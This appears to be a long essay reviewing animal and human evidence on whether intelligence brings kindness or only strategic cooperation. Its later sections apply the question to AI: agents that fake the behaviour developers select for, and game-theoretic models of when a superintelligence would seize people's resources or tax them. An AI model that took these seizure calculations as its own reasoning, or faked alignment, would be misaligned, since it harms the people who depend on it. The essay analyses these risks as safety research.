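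Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared reports of deception across primate species. After adjusting for how long researchers had watched each species, they found that those with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain made a significant difference. Zimmer (2004), in *Machiavellian Monkeys*, notes that the comparison covered only 18 species, and adds that deception is probably a sign of a wider social intelligence that primates also use to form alliances and keep track of them for years. Byrne similarly says, in a *New Scientist* report archived at ibiblio (2004), that he would have expected the same result for cooperative skill if he could have measured it, because cooperation and outwitting "are not opposed".

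In fact, cooperation may be what makes deception pay. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, use a simple model to show how. Suppose that help is worth 1.5 units to the animal that receives it and costs the helper 0.5, so that two animals that help each other gain 1.0 each. Cooperators refuse to help known cheats, but make a mistake in a fifth of cases. An open cheat living among them earns:

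0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3

Now suppose that a deceiver hides its cheating successfully 80 per cent of the time. It receives help on all those occasions, and by mistake on a fifth of the rest:

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) × 1.5 = 1.26

If the effort of deceiving is below 0.26, deceivers do better than honest cooperators. Deceivers then spread until they ruin the cooperation they depend on, unless cooperators get better at spotting them as they become common. Deceivers need cooperators because other deceivers would give them no help.

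McNally and Jackson then scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3 according to whether they form coalitions, share food and help to care for each other's young. The more cooperative species deceived more often, and neocortex size made no significant difference once the analysis included this score. The deception data are mostly anecdotes, as McNally and Jackson stress, and 24 species are too few to rule out an effect of the neocortex. Still, the result suggests that the same way of life can favour both helpfulness and trickery, so we can't tell from evidence that social life enlarged the brain whether social life also made animals kinder.

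### Which primates feed their neighbours

A more direct test is to give animals the chance to be generous. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, did this with 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, gibbons, chimpanzees and humans (three groups of Swiss kindergarten children). They looked for *proactive prosociality*, which means helping another without being asked and with no direct gain.

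They placed a board outside the mesh of the animals' cage, with a handle at one end and a food bowl at the other, more than two arm's lengths away. Pulling the handle brought the bowl up to the mesh, but the board slid back as soon as the animal let go. The animal at the handle could therefore never reach the food, but another member of the group could take it while the first held on.

The animals first learned to work the board with food beside the handle, where they could keep it. They then had five sessions of 70 trials with food in the distant bowl. These alternated with five control sessions in which the experimenter only tapped the empty bowl with a stick, to show whether the animals were pulling for fun. A group's score was the percentage of trials in which one animal delivered food to another, counting only the last two food sessions. By then, all the animals had had plenty of time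 to learn that pulling got them no food.

Groups that kept delivering food took a further test, in which a fine grid or a repositioned board kept everyone from reaching the food. Animals that had been pulling to feed others should have gradually stopped, while those pulling out of habit or because they couldn't resist the sight of food should have carried on. Burkart and colleagues report that even small-brained monkeys understood the task and passed the controls.

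They compared eight explanations for the differences between species. The table shows how much worse each explanation fitted than the best one. Statisticians usually regard a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence against the worse explanation.

| Possible explanation | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Care of infants by animals other than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting bonds between mates | 16 | 19.2 |
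| Tolerance of others at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Hunting in groups | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split up and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Species in which fathers, siblings or others help to look after infants delivered the most food. The most generous animals included marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys that carry and feed one another's young. One group of lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in its last ordinary session. The children fitted the same pattern, as humans also share the work of raising infants. Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains delivered slightly less food, but this weak effect disappeared after adjusting for infant care.

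This does not fit the simplest version of joint evolution, in which social intelligence and generosity grew together. Chimpanzees would then be far more generous than marmosets, since a chimpanzee's brain can weigh 450 grams and a marmoset's weighs about 8. Burkart and colleagues propose that our ancestors already had the intelligence of great apes when they began to share childcare, perhaps because young children could not find enough food on the savannah. In their account, shared care made our ancestors more willing to help, which turned individual cleverness into teaching, joint planning and eventually language. If so, kindness contributed to human intelligence at least as much as the reverse.

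### How far one experiment can carry the argument

The evidence for shared care rests on few independent cases. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that all the nonhuman species in the experiment that breed cooperatively belong to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. They could have inherited their generosity from one ancestor, for a reason unrelated to childcare. Burkart and colleagues accounted for ancestry and concluded that it had little influence on the result. But McNally and Jackson warn that such estimates are unreliable in small samples, and 15 species is a very small sample.

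A single score may also describe a species badly. Burkart and colleagues tested only one group in 11 of their 15 species, and *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2021) examines whether testing more groups would have changed the result. *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it might have. The researchers gave three groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a button that released fruit juice from a fountain, which was too far away for a chimpanzee to drink from while pressing the button. The 29 chimpanzees that regularly used the button pressed it more when others could drink the juice than when none of them could reach it. One group gave juice significantly more often than the others. In about a third of cases, though, the chimpanzee then left the button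 for the fountain, apparently hoping for a drink.

Outside primates, the evidence is mixed. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* links generosity to cooperative breeding in the crow family, though the effects of breeding and nesting habits differ between males and females. But in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) list cooperative breeders that failed to help in tests, including meerkats and carrion crows, and species without shared care that did, such as cichlid fish. Generosity varies even among marmosets. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance…*, Burkart (2015) found that groups with more female helpers gave less food away.

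These objections weaken the case that shared childcare explains generosity, but they give little reason to return to brain size as the explanation. Burkart and colleagues tested five groups of common marmosets, and the species still ranked among the most generous. Marmosets have small brains yet readily feed their neighbours, so this sort of helpfulness doesn't require much intelligence.

### The Siberian foxes

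An experiment in Siberia can show what would have happened under different selection, which comparisons between species can't. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. He and Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, scored each young fox on its response to a person who offered it food and tried to stroke it. In her 1999 account, *Early Canid Domestication*, Trut writes that they usually let no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited.

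By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the cubs were eager for human company. They whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. Some foxes in the tame line also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, and stress hormone levels in the line fell.

Brian Hare and colleagues tested the foxes' social skill in *Social cognitive evolution in captive foxes is a correlated by-product of experimental domestication* (2005). They hid food in one of two places, then pointed and looked at the right one. Dogs are good at following such gestures, while chimpanzees and wolves generally do worse. The tame cubs used the gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than cubs from a line not bred for tameness, although neither line was bred for this skill.

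So friendliness and social skill can evolve together even when breeders select only for friendliness. But the cubs had not necessarily become more intelligent. Foxes already pay attention to one another, and a frightened fox may be too busy watching a person's movements to learn anything from them. Hare and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which breeding reduced fear and aggression and so let the foxes use abilities they already had. Tameness is also different from kindness. The foxes enjoyed human company and used human gestures to find food for themselves, but the experiment did not test whether they would give up any of that food.

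Kathryn Lord and colleagues raised a different objection in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). Belyaev's founding foxes came from fur farms, and Lord and colleagues traced their ancestors to eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some Canadian farm foxes were already tame, and some had white patches. So Belyaev didn't turn wild animals into pets in a few decades, and tameness may not have caused the changes in his foxes' coats.

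The objection is weaker against the gesture test, because the unselected line also came from farmed foxes, and shared ancestry can't explain a difference between the two lines. Chance still could. Hare and colleagues tested a number of cubs, but they came from only two lines, and small breeding populations can diverge at random. Finding the same difference in a second pair of lines would have made the result much more convincing.

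### Did humans tame themselves?

Some researchers think that something similar happened to humans. According to *Prosociality in a despotic society*, the *self-domestication hypothesis* treats helpfulness as a by-product of selection against *reactive aggression*, meaning hot-tempered responses to provocation. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham proposes in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that our ancestors carried out this selection themselves. Once they could talk, the men in a group could conspire to kill a violent bully, and over many generations hot-tempered men left fewer descendants. But these killings would have required cold, planned violence, and Wrangham thinks humans kept the capacity for it. His hypothesis explains why people tolerate strangers better than it explains why they are generous to them.

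Hare and Wrangham have also suggested that bonobos domesticated themselves, because bonobos seem more peaceful than chimpanzees. If selection against aggression also produces generosity, bonobos should do well on the sliding-board test that Burkart and colleagues had used. Verspeek and colleagues gave that test to 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo. In 350 trials the adults gave nothing away, and three young bonobos delivered eight grape halves between them. The test therefore provided no evidence that becoming less aggressive makes an animal more giving. However, it covered only one group, and bonobos may not be so different from chimpanzees. Van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023) found in *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees…* that the two species overlap in how peacefully they feed together, and that an animal's group predicts this better than its species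 does.

### From differences between species to differences between people

Joint evolution could have made humans a clever and kind species without making the cleverest people the kindest, because a pattern across species can disappear or reverse within one. For example, large mammal species generally live longer than small ones, but large dog breeds die younger than small breeds.

A standard equation from evolutionary genetics, which Russell Lande developed in 1979, shows how two traits can evolve together without going together in individuals. For social skill and concern for others, the change in one generation is:

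change in skill = (variation in skill × selection for skill) + (shared variation × selection for concern)

change in concern = (shared variation × selection for skill) + (variation in concern × selection for concern)

"Variation" here means inherited differences between individuals. "Shared variation" measures how much the same genes affect both traits, or how strongly genes for the two tend to occur in the same individuals. Suppose skill and concern each have a variation of 1.

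| What happens | Shared variation | Selection for skill | Selection for concern | Change in skill | Change in concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group life rewards both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group life rewards only skill, but the traits share genes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Group life rewards only skill, and the traits share no genes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When group life rewards both traits, the population becomes cleverer and kinder with each generation. But if individual differences in the two traits have no shared causes, its cleverer members are no kinder than the rest. Humans could have this history, and it would not explain the correlations in the Swedish registers.

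Joint evolution can explain differences between people only if something connects the two traits in individuals. The traits might share genes, as tameness and skill with gestures perhaps do in foxes. Breeders could test this by crossing tame foxes with unselected ones and then breeding from the offspring. If the same genes produce both traits, the tame grandchildren should also follow gestures, but if the traits came together by chance, the link should mostly disappear. Mate choice could also connect intelligence and kindness. If intelligent people tend to marry kind people, their children will inherit genes for both traits more often than chance would predict.

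### Understanding people and caring about them

Intelligence seems to help people understand one another. Murphy and Hall's *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (2010) combined 38 samples with 2,988 participants who had taken an intelligence test and a test of judging strangers. In one such test, participants watch or listen to short clips of a woman and choose which of two descriptions fits what she is feeling or doing. The average correlation was 0.19, so intelligence accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how well people judge strangers.

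Understanding others, in turn, goes with treating them better. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel *theory of mind*. In a typical test for young children, a puppet hides a toy and leaves, someone moves the toy, and the child has to say where the puppet will look for it. A meta-analysis of 24 studies of children and teenagers found a correlation of 0.24 between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.31. The correlation was lower when teachers rated the behaviour (0.17) than when the children rated themselves (0.28), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

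These two correlations give a rough idea of how much good behaviour intelligence could produce by helping people understand each other. If understanding were the only connection between intelligence and prosocial behaviour, their correlation would be:

0.19 × 0.24 ≈ 0.05

This is about a quarter of the 0.19 implied by the Swedish figures on charitable giving. The calculation combines adults with children and ignores errors in the tests, which probably make both links look weaker than they are. It also assumes that understanding causes the good behaviour, but children who like other people may pay more attention to them and so understand them better. Still, the calculation suggests better understanding is at most a modest part of the explanation.

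Understanding is also useful to people who mean harm. In 1999 the psychologists Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham tested 193 children aged 7 to 10 on stories about what the characters thought and felt. Children who led the bullying in their class understood the stories better than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. A ringleader has to know what will hurt and who will join in. Another meta-analysis found only a very weak correlation, −0.08, between theory of mind and aggression. So the average link between theory of mind and helping probably depends on most children already caring about others to some extent. To care, they need the brain's social rewards as well as an accurate picture of other minds.

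### Selection and artificial agents

Lande's equation describes inheritance in animals, but a similar rule should apply to any process that keeps what succeeds. Artificial agents selected for how well they deal with others should gain social skill. They should gain concern for others only if the process rewards concern itself, or if concern comes with something else the process rewards. For example, agents rewarded for profitable negotiation should get better at predicting their partners, and might use that skill to find bargains that suit everyone or to discover who is easy to cheat.

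Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to make AI systems actively selfish. He argues that they already vary, pass traits to the next generation and survive according to how well they compete, which is all natural selection requires. He expects companies and armies to adopt whichever agents are most effective, and thinks these will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) presents a reply he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but compare the process to the domestication of dogs. Blind competition tends to favour selfishness, whereas breeders choose the traits they want, and dog breeders have mostly wanted friendliness.

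Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They add that competition between companies need not produce dangerous products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Such customer pressure works best when customers can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. If an AI agent cheats other people on a customer's behalf, the customer might never find out, or might not object.

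Boudry acknowledges that domestication has limits. Dogs still bite and cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding, because breeders never completely removed the instincts that natural selection gave their wild ancestors. He thinks an AI could lack a survival instinct altogether, since it has no wild ancestors. He also agrees with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous to let very intelligent machines compete in a truly Darwinian environment. His own standard implies that an AI would stop being domesticated if it took over the choice of its successors.

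The primate evidence suggests that Boudry draws the contrast between natural selection and deliberate breeding a little too sharply. Natural selection made marmosets generous without a breeder, apparently because their infants depend on help from the whole family. Boudry accepts that altruism can evolve under certain conditions, so he differs from Burkart and colleagues mostly in emphasis. In both natural selection and deliberate breeding, the result depends on which behaviour succeeds.

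Breeders also face the difficulty that, as Darwin wrote in a passage Boudry quotes, "Man can act only on external and visible characters." When Belyaev and Trut selected foxes for friendly behaviour, the foxes' stress hormones also fell, so the breeding changed more than outward behaviour. This probably worked because a frightened fox can't pretend to be calm. AI developers also select for behaviour they can see, but an agent with enough social skill could work out what they wanted to see and produce it without sharing their concern for others.

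## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas: cooperation among equals and unequals

An agent that cares about nobody may still behave well toward a partner it expects to meet again. Economists study this by having people play simple games for money. Their results include the strongest experimental evidence that intelligence itself makes people more cooperative, but the effect depends on each player being able to help or harm the other.

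### Why meeting again changes the game

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points one player earns in the version that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos used in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; journal version 2019).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
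| Player cooperates | R = 48 | S = 12 |
| Player defects | T = 50 | P = 25 |

Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 13 more if the partner defects. Two selfish players who meet only once will therefore both defect and earn 25 each, although they would have earned 48 each if both had cooperated.

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two people will play another. A player could then cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in every round after that. Against someone who follows this rule, steady cooperation earns an expected total of:

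R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

Defecting from the start earns T once and P in every later round:

T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperation earns at least as much as defection if:

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains today. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is:

(50 − 48) ÷ (50 − 25) = 0.08

Selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation if there is at least an 8 per cent chance of another round. If the chance is 75 per cent, cooperation earns an expected 192 points and defection only 125.

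Players don't need to like their partners to cooperate. *Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment in which people played against robots, with payoffs that made cooperation worthwhile only if δ was above 0.5. In the first round, 9.5 per cent of people cooperated when δ was 0.1, and 76 per cent did when it was 0.7.

### Sorting players by test score

Proto and colleagues gave students at the University of Warwick a test of abstract reasoning and invited them back two days later. They put the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others, without telling anyone how they chose the groups. When they asked about 100 students afterwards, only one or two guessed that the grouping had to do with intelligence. In each 45-minute session, the students played a series of repeated games, each with a new partner from their own group.

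When the chance of another round was 75 per cent, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. An early version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014), reported that cooperation in the low-scoring groups declined.

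Part of the difference came from mistakes. After both players cooperated in a round, defecting was a bad move against any strategy the researchers could identify. Players made this mistake about 2.5 per cent of the time overall, but lower scorers made it more often. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

Small differences in error rates can have large effects, as some invented figures show. Suppose two players begin by cooperating and play three more rounds, so that each has three chances to make a mistake. If each player errs 1 per cent of the time, the chance that someone does is:

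1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.06

If each errs 5 per cent of the time, it is 0.26. People whose partners have cheated them may then begin the next game by defecting, which spreads the damage through the group.

By the last five games, the groups were also using different strategies. The table gives Proto and colleagues' estimates. Conditional cooperators start by cooperating and defect in response to defection.

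| Group | Chance of another round | Always defected | Always cooperated | Cooperated conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 75% | 4% | 9% | 87% |
| Low-scoring | 75% | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| High-scoring | 50% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Low-scoring | 50% | 77% | 0% | 23% |

The lower scorers who always defected in the 75 per cent game could expect about 29 points a round, whereas conditional cooperation would have earned them about 36.

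When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, most of the gap disappeared because high scorers cooperated much less. Cooperation rose in only one of their four groups, which probably explains most of the remaining gap in the table.

At first sight this is odd, because 50 per cent is still far above the threshold of 8 per cent. But the threshold assumes that the partner is willing to cooperate. A conditional cooperator who meets a permanent defector loses 13 points in the first round, whatever the chance of another round. Against a willing partner, the expected gain from cooperating is 67 points if that chance is 75 per cent, but only 21 if it is 50 per cent. The share of willing partners that makes cooperation worth trying is therefore:

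13 ÷ (13 + 67) = 0.16 when the chance is 75 per cent

13 ÷ (13 + 21) = 0.38 when the chance is 50 per cent

In the low-scoring groups that played the 50 per cent game, only 23 per cent of players were willing to cooperate, so defection was the sensible choice. Even good odds do not guarantee cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) found that cooperation becomes established only under conditions stricter than theorists usually assume.

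### Foresight, self-control or kindness?

Greater kindness doesn't seem to explain why the high scorers cooperated. They were no more likely than the low scorers to cooperate in the first round, or to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or felt nice. Students who scored high on agreeableness did cooperate more at first, by about 10 percentage points, but this difference faded as the session went on.

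Intelligence mattered most when players had to weigh a gain now against a loss later. Proto and colleagues also tested the *stag hunt*, in which nobody can gain, even briefly, by abandoning a partner who cooperates. The higher- and lower-intelligence groups both soon learned to cooperate and kept cooperating.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for a direct effect. The researchers chose each student's partners but could not assign intelligence, so the high scorers may have differed in other ways. Self-control is an obvious candidate, since it also helps people resist a small immediate gain. However, groups of highly conscientious students cooperated less than other groups, apparently because they were too cautious to trust a partner.

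This kind of foresight may also keep intelligent people out of fights, but it is a weaker explanation for the charitable giving in the Swedish registers, because the people a charity helps can seldom return the favour.

### When there is no future to protect

If high scorers cooperate for the sake of later rewards, they should stop when there are none. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (2017), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this with 162 Spanish undergraduates. They measured each student's reasoning ability and altruism, using how much of €10 the student gave to a stranger as the measure of altruism. They then divided the students into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each.

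Each student played ten one-round games with changing partners, then three ten-round games, each with a single partner. Students who reasoned well cooperated less than the others in the one-round games but more in the first ten-round game. By the later ten-round games, all the groups cooperated at similarly high rates. The weaker reasoners seem to have learned from experience that cooperation was worthwhile in repeated games, which the stronger ones had worked out on their own.

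In the early single games, altruistic students cooperated more, but students who were better at reasoning cooperated less. A player who reasons well can see that a stranger they will not meet again cannot repay a favour or punish a betrayal.

Intelligence does not consistently make people more selfish or kinder in single encounters. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues cite a study by Burks and others of about 1,000 trainee truck drivers, who played a single game in which one player moved first. Those with higher IQs sent more money to a stranger when they moved first. When they moved second, they were more generous to partners who had been generous and less generous to those who had not.

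### When players know who is cleverer

In mixed groups, more intelligent players can help the others learn to cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found more cooperation overall when players with high and low intelligence scores played together than when they played separately. Low scorers earned more in mixed groups, while high scorers earned less.

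Those players did not know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023), 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt took a test of 36 visual puzzles, then played repeated games. In half of the conditions, players saw their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's. One hundred of the 430 played the prisoner's dilemma with the Warwick payoffs and a 75 per cent chance of another round.

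When scores were shown, the higher scorer in a pair was about 12 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation, and the effect was stronger when the scores were further apart. Evidence on the lower scorers' behavior was mixed, but their partners' distrust clearly hurt them. They earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds, while the higher scorers gained nothing. In a 2021 draft, Lambrecht and colleagues report that the higher scorers eventually learned that defecting wasn't profitable and went back to cooperating.

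The other participants played the *battle of the sexes*, a game in which two players earn points only if they settle on the same one of two outcomes, but each prefers a different one. In one version, the player who got their preferred outcome earned 48 points and their partner earned 25. When scores were visible, higher scorers held out for their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often. Pairs then failed to agree more often, so the higher scorers didn't get their preferred outcome any more often, and the lower scorers got theirs less often.

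Cutting the smaller payoff from 25 to 12 reversed this, and the higher scorers gave way more often. Lambrecht and colleagues first suggested that the higher scorers were compensating their partners for an unfair game. The later version of the paper suggests instead that weaker players had more reason to hold out, so pushing them was pointless. The second explanation doesn't require the higher scorers to be kind, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

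Knowing that a partner is less able can therefore weaken trust and encourage bullying, though not in every game. Both players had the same two choices, so a low scorer could punish a high scorer as severely as anyone else could. The experiments do not show how high scorers would treat partners who lacked that power.

### Cooperation without equal power

That possibility is central to an argument about AI in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010). Fox and Shulman consider three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people well. The agent might cooperate because cooperation benefits it, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is likely to make a very intelligent AI benevolent unless its designers deliberately arrange it.

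Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox explained the weakness of cooperation for advantage. It depends on other people's ability to monitor, reward and punish, and people may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. Fox's example was how people treat horses. A benevolent disposition can be useful for similar reasons, since people prefer to deal with someone whose goodwill they can see, but an agent that doesn't need their trust gains little from it.

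People sometimes start helping others for a reward and come to care about them. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox co-edited, argues that a powerful AI would be unlikely to change like this, for the same reason that Soares and Yudkowsky's cube-making AI would keep its goal. Cannon objects that people and even existing programs balance competing goals, so a superintelligence need not be so rigid. That makes a change in its goals possible, but it doesn't explain why the change would favour people.

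According to the same entry, benevolence is useful to an AI only when people are roughly as powerful as it is. An invented extension of the prisoner's dilemma suggests this condition is too strict.

Suppose that two players cooperate and earn 48 points each per round, but the stronger can seize the weaker one's share. It would then get 96 points in that round, minus a cost K for the fight and any retaliation. The partnership would be over, and the stronger player would earn V in each later round by using everything itself. Cooperation is the better choice if:

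48 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 96 − K + δV ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to:

K ≥ 48 + (V − 48) × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The first 48 is the loot. The rest is what the stronger player gains or loses later by no longer having a partner.

| Stronger player's later earnings alone, V | Cost below which seizing pays, δ = 0.75 | Same, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | cooperation pays even if seizing is free | cooperation pays even if seizing is free |
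| 40 | 24 | cooperation pays even if seizing is free |
| 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 60 | 84 | 276 |

In the top row, the weaker player can't fight back at all, but is safe because the stronger one would earn so little alone. Cooperation therefore doesn't require equal power, as long as the weaker player is useful enough. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that groups that pose no threat to each other often cooperate because each supplies something the other values.

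Patience, or caring more about the future, makes cooperation more attractive to a stronger player that earns more with a partner than alone. If the player earns more alone, patience makes seizure more attractive instead, because the player gives more weight to the later gains. The foresight that helped the Warwick students cooperate could therefore lead an agent to get rid of partners it no longer needed.

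### What could keep cooperation worthwhile

A stronger player may not know that it is stronger. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might well lose a conflict has less reason to start one. In the invented game, take the bottom row of the table with δ at 0.75 and suppose that seizing costs nothing. Success is then worth 276 points in total, and cooperation is worth 192. If failure is worth nothing, an attempt pays only if its chance of success is above:

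192 ÷ 276 = 0.70

Shulman suggests that people could also make cooperation more rewarding. If they gave the stronger player 60 of the 96 points in each round, cooperation would be worth 240, and the required chance of success would rise to 0.87. But success would become more certain as the stronger player's advantage grew, so uncertainty protects people best while the two sides are still close in strength.

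In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) offers a more hopeful analysis. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He then weakens the people's position one step at a time.

| People's position | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing must cost them less than accepting the theft |
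| They can't punish, but can move to a rival AI | Takes only part of it | The AI must be patient, and the rival must take less |
| They can neither punish nor leave | Taxes them | The AI must care enough about what they will produce later |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | The AI must be willing to wait, and people must be able to produce less |

The reasoning for taxes is much like that for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the AI could take 100 units now and 10 in each later round, because ruined people produce little, or else take 40 in every round. Taxing is the better choice if δ is at least:

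(100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.67

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it would have no natural lifespan. But an AI that taxes people because it is patient isn't being kind to them. He accepts that the arrangement could amount to slavery, in which the AI looks after people only as far as that makes them more productive.

The last three cases also depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson argues that it could want this even if it were better than people at every task, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. But the secretary needs food, housing and an office, and the surgeon can't legally take these and use them for something more profitable. An AI that could take people's land and energy would compare the zinc they supply with what it could make from those resources.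 If it could make something worth more than the zinc, the game would move to the bottom row of the earlier table, where a more patient AI has more reason to seize the resources.

Rival AIs would protect people only if they offered better terms and couldn't agree among themselves to stop competing. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests people could compensate it for stopping, but they would need to have something it wanted.

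### Who capable agents will cooperate with

If intelligence improves conduct mainly by helping agents see what is in their interest, we should expect capable artificial agents to cooperate with anyone who can help or hurt them. They would keep agreements with one another, and with people for as long as people can help or hurt them. They would become less cooperative toward people who can no longer do either, even if the agents' own intelligence and goals stay the same.

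Rough equality of power is, like sympathy, a precondition for cooperation that humans share. It is easy to overlook because it nearly always holds. Even the cleverest person depends on others for food and medical care, and can't defeat the police alone.

Developers already have language models play economic games, and they could test the prediction by gradually reducing a partner's ability to help or retaliate. An agent that cooperates only for its own advantage should stop once cooperation no longer benefits it, while one that cares about its partner should continue. Among agents that cooperate only for advantage, the more capable ones should identify the stopping point more accurately.

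## The top of the human range, and extrapolating beyond it

People are roughly equal in power, and they are alike in many other ways. Everyone who has taken an intelligence test had a human brain, a human body and a childhood among other humans, and about 99.7 per cent of people score between 55 and 145. This narrow range does not itself create the link between intelligence and good behaviour, because narrowing a range usually weakens a correlation.

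### What narrowness can explain

College students differ less in intelligence than the whole population does. Kulikowski and Ganzach (2024), in *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research*, point out that intelligence may therefore correlate only weakly with students' later success even if it matters a great deal. Suppose we study a group with half the usual spread in ability, and ability affects conduct just as it does in everyone else. A correlation of r in the whole population then becomes:

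0.5r ÷ √(1 − 0.75r²)

The correlation of 0.19 implied by the Swedish figures on charitable giving would fall to 0.10. Researchers who evaluate medical school entrance tests correct for this problem. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses the scores of all applicants to estimate how well the tests would have predicted grades without selection.

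If human ability varied more and nothing else changed, we should therefore expect a stronger link between ability and good conduct, but other things would probably change too. Within Bostrom's small cluster of human minds, ability can vary while almost everything else about the mind stays the same. Researchers who study this cluster are measuring how intelligence affects conduct in minds that also get hungry, fear pain and usually feel sympathy. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that brains which look alike can still work very differently. People with psychopathy are an example, though their brains are still human ones, if unusual.

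### Curves that agree only among people

The narrow range also limits what anyone can learn about the shape of the relation. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) imagine a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. It also implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000, which is silly, but nothing in the calculation shows that. The usual margins of error don't help much, because they are valid only if the model is still correct that far from the data.

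King and Zeng prove a general version of this. Take two models that make the same prediction in the middle of the data, and suppose that one curve is never steeper than L₁ and the other never steeper than L₂. At a distance d from the middle, their predictions can differ by at most:

(L₁ + L₂) × d

The models may still agree far away, but the room for disagreement grows with the distance.

An invented example shows how large the disagreement can become. Let z be a person's distance from the average IQ in standard deviations, so that an IQ of 130 gives z = 2. Here are three formulas for average conduct, also in standard deviations:

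steady rise: 0.2z

levelling off: 0.21z ÷ √(1 + z²/25)

turning down: 0.21z − 0.0025z³

| IQ | Steady rise | Levelling off | Turning down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.40 |
| 85 | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 130 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 400 | 4.00 | 1.02 | −15.8 |

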